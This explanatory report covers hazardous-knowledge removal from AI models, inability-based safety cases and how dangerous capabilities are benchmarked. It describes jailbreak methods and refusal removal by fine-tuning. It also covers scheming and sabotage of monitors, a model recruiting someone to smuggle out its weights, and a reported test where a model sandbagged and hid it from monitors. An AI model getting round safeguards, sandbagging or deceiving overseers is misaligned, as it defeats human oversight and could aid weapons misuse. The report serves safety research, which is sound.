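# Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models, and whether inability can protect against both misuse and misalignment

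## What is the difference between a model that will not help and one that cannot?

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Developers mostly deal with this hazardous knowledge through refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests that it could still answer. A more drastic approach is to make the model unable to answer them. Developers can remove the relevant material from the training data beforehand (filtering), or alter the finished model until it loses what it learned (unlearning).

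Removing hazardous knowledge appeals both to people who fear that a terrorist could use a capable model and to people who fear that training could leave the model itself with aims nobody intended. Removal seems to address both worries, but how well it does so depends largely on how models acquire knowledge.

### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, the developer runs text through the network, has it predict what comes next, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights after each error. This stage takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote. The developer doesn't enter facts by hand, and any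 knowledge of viruses the model acquires is spread across the weights, so there is no single entry an engineer could find and delete.

Models learn facts largely through repetition. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the number of times a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. *LMEnt* (2025), which traced a model's knowledge back to its training documents, found that the model also kept losing some facts while it learned others.

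Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how models learn and forget facts under controlled conditions. They invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. Then they fine-tuned eight models on the sentences (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data). The models could generally confirm a fact ("is Hoibalbali the cure?") before they could supply it ("what is the cure?"). After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answer collapsed, while their ability to confirm it faded slowly and then levelled off. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google showed a similar gap between confirming and supplying facts, and never became fully reliable on winning lottery numbers, which few web pages repeat.

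This means a filter can probably miss a few documents without the model learning what they contain. It also makes asking questions a less reliable test of ignorance, since a model that cannot produce an answer may still recognise it.

### What refusal training changes

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it gets, dangerous or not. Developers then fine-tune it into an assistant, partly by training it to refuse harmful requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes two kinds of data for refusal training. Developers can collect sample replies that decline a harmful request and train the model to imitate them. Or they can collect pairs of replies, mark the harmless one as better, and train the model to produce more replies like it.

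Neither procedure requires the model to lose what it knows. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning seems to put only a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and that harmlessness training mostly changes the first few words of the reply. Someone who gets the model past those words can still get the knowledge from it.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Attackers have asked models to play a character, written requests in Morse code or Swahili, and split a dangerous task into steps that look innocent one at a time. Leading models now resist most of the older tricks, but people keep finding new ones. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

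Refusals are even easier to remove for anyone who can retrain the model. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo refusal training, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a review of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. The model stops refusing but keeps its hazardous knowledge. Work reviewed in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) suggests that it may also still carry an internal signal that a request is harmful, even while it answers.

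*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examined whether better training could make refusal more robust. It compared three methods on three fairly small models: imitating refusals, imitating refusals together with the reasoning behind them, and learning from preferred replies. The choice of method changed how the network computed a refusal, but no method achieved all three of the study's goals, which were to avoid dependence on a few fragile components, preserve general ability, and keep refusal correctable by small edits. Large developers also put filters and monitoring around their products, so these results do not settle how well a leading system holds up, though they do suggest that refusal alone is weak protection.

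### Two dangers and their usual remedies

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, such as a hacker using one to attack a power grid. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which may cause harm. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the user or the AI has the bad intent, because the remedies differ. Their broad definition of misalignment includes both a chatbot that flatters users because human raters rewarded flattery and a model that hides its aims until after its release.

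Misuse came to look like a security problem because other industries already had similar problems. Banks check who their customers are, and companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous pathogens. An AI company can likewise vet its users, watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and guard the weights against thieves. It can do all this without understanding much about what goes on inside the model.

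None of those measures corrects a model with the wrong aims. Developers choose the training, but they cannot directly see what the model learned from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced the same behaviour. Misalignment therefore became a research problem of how to find out what a model is aiming at and how to supervise it on work that its supervisors cannot judge.

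The line between misuse and misalignment has blurred somewhat. Shah and colleagues propose treating a model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and a monitor on its actions, which is a security approach. They also mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights.

Both dangers also depend on capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for people to lose control of an AI system: the system must have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. A human attacker similarly needs a capable model, a motive and access. Vetting, monitoring and alignment research address motive or opportunity, while removing knowledge addresses capability.

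### Where knowledge can come out

The Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards into five families. It classes the removal of hazardous knowledge as "capability limitation", the only family meant to change what the model can do. Refusal training belongs to behavioural alignment. The other three families are detection and intervention (for instance, software that spots and blocks suspicious requests), access control, and support for defenders outside the company.

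A developer can step in before, during or after training. Before training, software can filter out documents about, say, enhancing a pathogen, so the model is never trained on them. Filtering a whole training set is expensive, and some errors will get through. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may gain a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that are each harmless.

A developer can try to confine hazardous knowledge during training instead of excluding it. A technique called gradient routing directs the adjustments from hazardous documents mainly to one chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes at the end. Shah and colleagues find this attractive because the chosen part tends to absorb a hazardous document's content even if the document is mislabeled as harmless. They also caution that it is unknown how much the technique weakens a model's general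 abilities.

Unlearning removes knowledge from a model after training. The developer typically takes a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep, then changes the weights so that performance drops on the first and holds on the second. This takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. But it can be unclear whether the knowledge has left the weights (erasure) or has only stopped showing in the answers (suppression), a doubt that filtering mostly avoids. Shah and colleagues propose a demanding standard: restoring the ability should take about as many resources as teaching it to a model that never had it. They wrote that it was disputed whether any unlearning method met that standard.

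All three approaches require deciding what to remove. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, rank knowledge by hazard. In biology, textbook facts about the cell are at the bottom, expert virology, including methods for reconstructing viruses, is in the middle, and a recipe for smallpox is at the top. They aim to remove the middle layer and so put the top one out of reach, and they wrote a multiple-choice test to measure progress. Much of the middle layer is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Vaccine researchers need virology, and network defenders need to know how attacks work. Li and colleagues therefore suggest serving the reduced model to the public and the full one to approved professionals.

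### Why it matters who holds the weights

That arrangement depends on closed weights. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can screen requests, ban customers and fix faults. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor its use. Users can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Closed weights could also be stolen, which would put the thief's copy beyond the company's controls too.

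The choice of method has depended on whether the model is closed or open. Li and colleagues had closed models in mind when they favoured unlearning over filtering. If a customer used a company's online fine-tuning service to put filtered knowledge back, the company could apply unlearning to the customer's version before running it. Once the weights are public, the company can no longer step in this way. EleutherAI, a non-profit group that releases open models, therefore filtered the training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reasoning that even a fully jailbroken model is of little use to an attacker if it never learned the subject.

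### One question, three models

Suppose that the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari were a dangerous secret, and that someone asks three models for it.

The answer appeared many times in the refusing model's pretraining data, but the model refuses to give it. If the user asks again and has the model play a pharmacist in a novel, it may well reply "Hoibalbali", which is correct. If the weights are open, a short round of fine-tuning would get the answer without role-play.

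The unlearned model gives a wrong or garbled reply. Role-play may get past any refusal, but the model still has no usable answer to give, which was Li and colleagues' main argument for the method. But the reply doesn't show whether the name has been removed from the weights. The model might still answer yes to "is it Hoibalbali?", as some of Davidson and colleagues' models could after they had stopped producing the name. Further training might also bring the answer back, even if the training is on something else. One kind of suppression stopped working when EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

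A model trained on data filtered to remove a name never learned that name. It may guess, perhaps fluently, and a jailbreak will produce a more confident guess. Further training on unrelated text should not help, because the model has no knowledge of the name to recover. The user has to supply it, either by training the model on documents that contain it or by pasting one into the prompt. For a single name this would be pointless, since the user would already have the answer. But building a weapon takes many facts and the skill to combine them, so a model that could read the right papers for a novice might still be useful to them.

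### The shared claim

The Frontier Model Forum describes the aim of capability limitation as a model that can neither help a person who asks for help with harm nor pursue harm on its own. Shah and colleagues make the same connection when they discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given use. They reason that a model too poor at hacking to do damage in a skilled person's hands probably could not do that damage by itself either, even if it were misaligned. On this view, the same evidence that a model cannot do a given harm addresses both misuse and misalignment, so the developer need not establish whether every user is honest or whether the model's aims are sound.

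## What must be true for an inability argument to hold?

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to justify a system's safety by showing that they had followed the design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. In a safety case, the company names a level of risk that it must stay below, such as a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. It then argues that the risk is below that level, presents its evidence, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the company persuades them otherwise.

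Aircraft engineers can argue that an aircraft is safe largely from its design, because they specified how the parts should behave. AI developers find out what a model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). AI safety cases therefore rely heavily on tests, and the simplest thing a test can show is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

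### The argument in five premises

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a robber and a diamond to explain four arguments that a model is safe. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail (control, where restrictions keep a capable model from doing harm), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). It may also be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability). An inability argument cannot rely on restrictions, so the developer has to claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and run it without them.

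To support that claim, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) works out how a user or the model itself might cause a catastrophe. Directly testing whether a model can build a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that call for similar abilities. To test whether a chatbot could write a bioweapon manual for a terrorist, Clymer and colleagues suggest asking it questions about bioweapon development, with a score above 50% as the warning sign. To test whether a model could earn money and copy itself across the internet, they suggest having it set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The developer then trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and checks whether it still fails.

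Clymer and colleagues set out this reasoning in six steps. Merging the two that concern the red team leaves five premises:

1. The testers know the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks cannot cause the harm in any of those ways.
3. The model fails the tasks, even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
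5. The model stays unable for as long as anyone can use it.

No red team will think of everything, so for premise 1 Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team do about as well as the likely attackers. They also want regulators to hear from outside experts who argue that the system is dangerous.

Premise 2 depends on a theory of what makes the harm difficult. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, object to safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the hands-on skill that written instructions supposedly can't convey. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, a model could fail a test of laboratory know-how and still give a determined amateur enough help to cause the harm.

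Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, the best available check on premise 4. Failure under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is weaker evidence of inability because the model may never have produced a successful attempt to reward. But supervised fine-tuning can also lead testers to underestimate a model. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If all the worked examples use exact mathematics, fine-tuning steers the model away from its better method.

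Premise 5 is difficult because models can change after release. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model that keeps learning might pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Users can also connect a model to tools and other software, known as scaffolding. Shah and colleagues mention a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a hacking benchmark up to twentyfold.

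An inability argument usually relies on a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of better prompting and scaffolding, plus further training with over a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

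### A worked example from hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines what an inability argument could look like for cyberattacks, without a particular model in mind. It lists the claims a developer would have to make, the evidence for each, and the "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might not be enough.

The main claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, and novel attacks. The developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has foreseen, so it promises to watch for new ones after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. Even a textbook inability case therefore depends partly on this promise rather than on inability. The promise is weaker for an open-weight model, which the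 developer cannot take offline, and any company has a strong incentive not to withdraw its product.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It starts with those that require the least skill, because a model that can't help with them probably can't help with harder ones. In the example, a person without technical expertise wants to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims the model would not raise this person to the next skill level, that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

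The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. To choose a pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices score with only internet search. An experiment would be the best way to measure this, although volunteers may not be as determined as criminals. A developer in a hurry to release might also pick exercises that the model happens to be bad at, so Goemans and colleagues suggest having outsiders check the selection.

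The argument then needs test results. In some tests people work with the model's help, and in others the model works alone, because a skilled attacker could build it into an agent that does better than the attacker would by chatting with it. Even if the model scores below the apprentices on every test, the developer still has to show that the testers got the most out of it, which can mean trying prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. A hostile government might get more out of it by training it on a secret collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a cautious pass mark, so that a model somewhat stronger than its test results suggested would still not be dangerous.

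Some of the claims have no evidence behind them. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that they have identified all the main reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities, which could change the conclusion considerably. A developer who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

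### When the model is the attacker

Shah and colleagues write that many inability arguments about misuse "can be directly adapted to the misalignment case", and they expect developers to reuse large parts of the same tests. The main change is to premise 1, since testers now have to consider what the model might do on its own initiative.

Balesni and colleagues apply the argument to scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They say a developer can argue either that the model is unable to scheme or that it could not cause serious harm even if it did scheme and nobody tried to stop it.

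To scheme, a model has to realise that people with opposing goals have power over it. It then has to play along for a while, evade their oversight, or try to change their goals. Shah and colleagues add that it must understand the situation it is deployed in and act subtly enough to hide its motives. A developer who tests for these abilities need not design a separate test for every harm a schemer might do. But models will probably pass these tests before they pass tests for particular harms, so this version of the argument will stop holding sooner. Balesni and colleagues thought in 2024 that leading models were already on the verge of such reasoning, though still in a form that people could easily oversee. The argument also doesn't cover a model that someone has deliberately trained to plant security flaws in code, which could do damage without being able to scheme.

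Inability to cause harm is closer to the misuse argument, and tests of weapons knowledge and hacking are relevant to both. But a misaligned model could also cause harm in ways that misuse tests don't usually cover. It might sabotage the systems that monitor AI, distort the results of safety research, or persuade a political leader or company executive to do something extreme. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses would not obviously prevent any of these. A misaligned model might also fail tests on purpose, which would undermine premise 4.

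### Models that are simply too weak

Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One could call this natural inability, because GPT-2 is just weak and nobody removed anything from it to make it safe. A developer creates engineered inability by using filtering or unlearning on a model that would otherwise be capable enough to be dangerous.

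The two kinds of inability can produce the same score on a proxy task but leave different margins of safety. GPT-2 is bad at nearly everything a weapon-maker would need. A filtered model may reason very well but have one gap in its knowledge, which its general ability may help a user, or the model itself, to fill.

The drawback of natural inability is that developers are working to get rid of it. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that early safety cases for AI would rely on inability, and that later ones mostly could not, because models would eventually cross the danger thresholds. Within a year, Anthropic could no longer rely on inability for some weapons. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its next level of protection. Anthropic described the extra protection as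 a precaution. An inability argument fails as soon as the developer can no longer show that the model is incapable, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as having reached CB-1. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and lifted the relevant safeguards in a restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. These safeguards would have little purpose if the model lacked the ability to do those tasks.

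For known weapons, then, Anthropic relies on control. Its main tool is a set of classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the classifiers had not covered the contractors' chats during the eleven months to April 2026. This gap would matter much less if the model did not have the hazardous knowledge.

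For novel weapons, the safety argument still relies partly on inability. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Those safeguards already exceeded what the thresholds required. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections for both CB-1 and CB-2 although it thought the model had reached only CB-1. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups and to run more tests with human participants.

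The CB-2 threshold has also changed. An earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The 2026 wording concerns whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher, which would make it easier to say that a model falls below it.

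Anthropic makes a similar argument about automating AI research, which could speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to manage it. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. The evidence for such claims is getting weaker. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside assessment of the company's February 2026 report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, says that by August the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to be informative. Premise 3 requires the model to fail, so once it passes, the developer needs harder tests or a different argument.

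A model's weakness can also serve as part of a control system. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give a malicious user less help. This works only while the weaker model remains weak enough, and Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1.

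### Which premise removal would supply

Removal is meant to make premise 3 true of a model that would otherwise pass the tests. A developer who removes virology knowledge from a model wants it to keep failing the virology tasks while it gets better at everything else.

Clymer and colleagues' ratings show why removing facts is attractive. They rate ordinary tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence but weak on scalability, meaning the argument will not work for very powerful models. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous ability. They rate the removal of facts as strong on scalability, because some attacks require particular facts however clever the attacker is. For instance, it may be impossible to hack a server without knowing something about its operating system. But they think removal can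 provide moderate assurance at best. A model could still talk a human into helping it, and a developer might not be able to remove that skill without damaging the model's general reasoning.

They also class filtering and unlearning as control rather than inability, and Shah and colleagues list the suppression of capabilities among control measures. This classification matters because it assumes the developer can keep intervening. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer who keeps checking whether the model has relearned the dangerous facts and, if it has, erases them again or resets the model's memory. To do this, the developer must keep the weights to itself. In an open-weight model, the knowledge has to stay out even when other people retrain the model and connect it to new tools. Removal supports a full inability argument only if premise 5 is true under those conditions.

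Removal also complicates the test behind premises 3 and 4. Testers fine-tune a model to reveal an ability it may be hiding, but fine-tuning on enough examples will also teach it an ability it never had. If an unlearned model passes after fine-tuning, the testers have to decide whether it had the knowledge before fine-tuning. The amount of training it needed helps them decide. A model that recovers virology after a few examples had probably kept most of it, while one that meets Shah and colleagues' standard for removal would have to learn it from scratch.

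Removing knowledge does nothing to support premises 1 and 2. If the red team is wrong about what an attacker needs to know, the developer will remove the wrong material, and the model may fail every proxy task but still be useful to the attacker.

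## How is hazardous knowledge measured, and what does a low score show?

Many studies of removal use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues published in 2024. A public test made of real weapons instructions would help attackers, so the questions cover related knowledge instead. The test has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%.

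### How WMDP stands in for dangerous knowledge

At the time, many of the tests that governments and AI companies used were private, and each covered only a few routes to a weapon. Li and colleagues wanted a broad test that anyone could run. They started by describing the steps an attacker would have to take. A hacker, for instance, has to scout the target, find a flaw and write code to exploit it, break in, and keep control without being noticed. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions that an attacker might face during these steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop.

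Some of the questions cover precursors of dangerous knowledge. For example, published research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a step towards designing new ones. Others cover closely related knowledge, especially in chemistry, where a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive and the questions stop just short of the sensitive part. The rest cover components. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to combine them.

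"The WMDP Benchmark" also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. It tested a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on both sets before and after applying RMU, its unlearning method. The model's accuracy on the two sets was similar both times, so the public questions seem to track more dangerous knowledge. But the check covered only one model and one unlearning method, and the withheld questions came from the same project, so they probably share any flaws in how the public ones were written.

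Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They claim less for high scores, because a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of making a weapon. Developers who remove hazardous knowledge rely on the claim about low scores.

High scores are now common. GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions in 2024, and the four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%. The biology questions are therefore of little use for judging which of two strong models is more dangerous, though they can still show whether removing hazardous knowledge had an effect.

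### Right answers without the knowledge

Picking the longest answer works well on WMDP, even for someone who doesn't know the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions, and EleutherAI later put the figure at 46%. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, chose "All of the above" even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list. The model answered 172 questions correctly whatever the order of the options, and it still got 39 of them right in every order when the researchers left out the question.

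EleutherAI gave three larger models only the answer options, without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. It then dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving a "robust" set of 868. This may have removed some good questions too. In one of them, only the correct option accurately describes how an influenza virus copies itself, so a model could use its knowledge of virology to pick it out without seeing the question.

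EleutherAI also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them and most of the usual tricks fail. The software shows the model the question, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, and corrects for length. This version has 1,076 questions, because EleutherAI removed 197 that made no sense without visible options (one had "Both A and C" as an answer).

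These corrections affect how well removal appears to have worked. EleutherAI's ordinary model scored 53% on the full biology test but 43% on the robust questions. The model it trained on the most strictly filtered data scored 40% and 35%, so some of what looked like leftover knowledge was probably good guessing. The filtered model might also have done badly because it had seen fewer multiple-choice questions in training. To check this, EleutherAI trained an ordinary and a filtered model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with the hazardous biology screened out. Both gained only about two percentage points.

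Some of the cybersecurity questions are guessable too. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 questions after an attack meant to restore unlearned knowledge. The attack raised accuracy on 21 of them, and the longest option was correct in 11 of those 21, compared with one of the other seven. One of the questions that recovered most was about the purpose of "max_len", a setting in a software-testing tool. A reader could guess the answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input, without knowing anything about hacking. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some apparent relearning may just be a model getting better at guessing again.

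### How low should an ignorant model score?

The ideal score after unlearning would be 25% if every question tested hazardous knowledge and no answer could be guessed at better than chance. But some of the questions are harmless, and a model should still answer those correctly. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) had people read 128 of the cybersecurity questions, and these readers judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 was about which command changes a file's permissions. If the sample is representative, about 310 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions are harmless.

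Easley and Farquhar used this count to work out a more realistic target for Gemma 2 9B, a model that scored 58% on the cybersecurity test before unlearning. Suppose that after ideal unlearning it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and still gets 58% of the 20 harmless ones right. Its expected score is then:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) ÷ 128 = (27 + 11.6) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

So the target is about 30%. It could be higher, because the harmless questions tend to be easy. If the model got all 20 right, it would score (27 + 20) ÷ 128, or about 37%. Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method scored the same, so they had some reason to favour a generous target. Another reader might also count fewer questions as harmless. On the other hand, they assume pure chance on the dangerous questions, and a model with no relevant knowledge could beat chance by using the tricks, which would raise the target.

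A score below what an ignorant guesser would get therefore doesn't show better removal. Zephyr-7B scored 31% on the biology questions after RMU, well below the 46% that anyone can get by picking the longest answer. EleutherAI's strictly filtered model, which is about the same size and had seen little of the material, scored 40%. RMU more likely disrupted Zephyr's handling of any text that resembled virology than made it ignorant, since an ignorant model could still have used tricks like picking the longest answer. A model that unlearning has ruined completely would also score about 25%, so researchers report WMDP together with tests of general knowledge.

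### Tests closer to the work

WMDP mostly measures whether a model can recognise facts. Newer tests come closer to measuring what an attacker would need. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs several on practical problems, such as working out why an experiment with a virus has failed. In three of them, the model must select every correct statement, and no others, from a list of four to ten. A list of four allows 15 possible selections and a list of ten allows 1,023, so random guessing rarely succeeds, and picking the longest answer doesn't help.

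Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models on these tests. The expert scores in the table are approximate reference points, and on some tests the experts answered only questions in their own field.

| Test | What the model has to do | Experts | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Answer questions about routine laboratory work | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
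| World-Class Biology | Solve research problems in its own words | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Troubleshoot work with pathogens that could serve as weapons | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert score on the human-pathogen test. Closed models have also kept improving. SecureBio found that one pre-release model scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any model it had tested before.

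These tests still consist of questions, and a model that can explain a procedure may not be able to carry it out. Other tests give the model software tools and a task. In one, the model has to divide a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a company could make and a laboratory could rejoin. A program then checks the design. Three of the open models passed on every completed attempt, and Beam passed on 82%. The test uses only ten sequences, though, and nobody made the DNA, so Reflection AI cautions that the designs might fail in a real laboratory.

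The difference is especially clear in cybersecurity. A WMDP question might be about what a hacking tool does, while a task test requires the model to use the tool. The model might have to break into a simulated network, move from one machine to the next and recover from its mistakes. Leading models now do very well on some hacking tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity task test. OpenAI had already put an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its "High" capability category for cybersecurity as well as for biology and chemistry. Success on a task is better evidence of danger than a high WMDP score because the model has carried out the task, though only under test conditions.

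Task tests also show that a low WMDP score is incomplete evidence of inability, because WMDP tests what a model remembers, without the documents or web search that an attacker could supply.

### Low scores with other causes

A model can also fail a test it is able to pass, for example by refusing to answer. In Li and colleagues' version of WMDP, the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, which gives it little chance to refuse. Refusals are a bigger problem when the model writes its own answers or works on a task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which a model tries to design DNA that gets past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards set a new record. The version with safeguards refused the task, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing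 about what the model could do.

Knowledge tests can be misleading in the same way. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35% to 90% of the questions on some of SecureBio's tests. Once SecureBio corrected for the refusals, both scored higher than the pre-release model that had set the virology record.

An average score can also understate a model's ability. On a similar DNA-screening task, Beam averaged 28%, but 52% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. An attacker can try repeatedly and may care more about the best attempt than the typical one. A model might also fail on purpose. According to MindStudio's account of OpenAI's tests, researchers told GPT-6 Astra to give worse answers than it could and to hide that it was doing so, and the monitoring systems rarely detected this.

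### Tests with people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model's help, which no test of the model alone can measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On the human-pathogen test, novices scored 41% with a model and 10% with only the internet.

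The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

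The models did help somewhat. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So few people finished that the overall effect is very uncertain. Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

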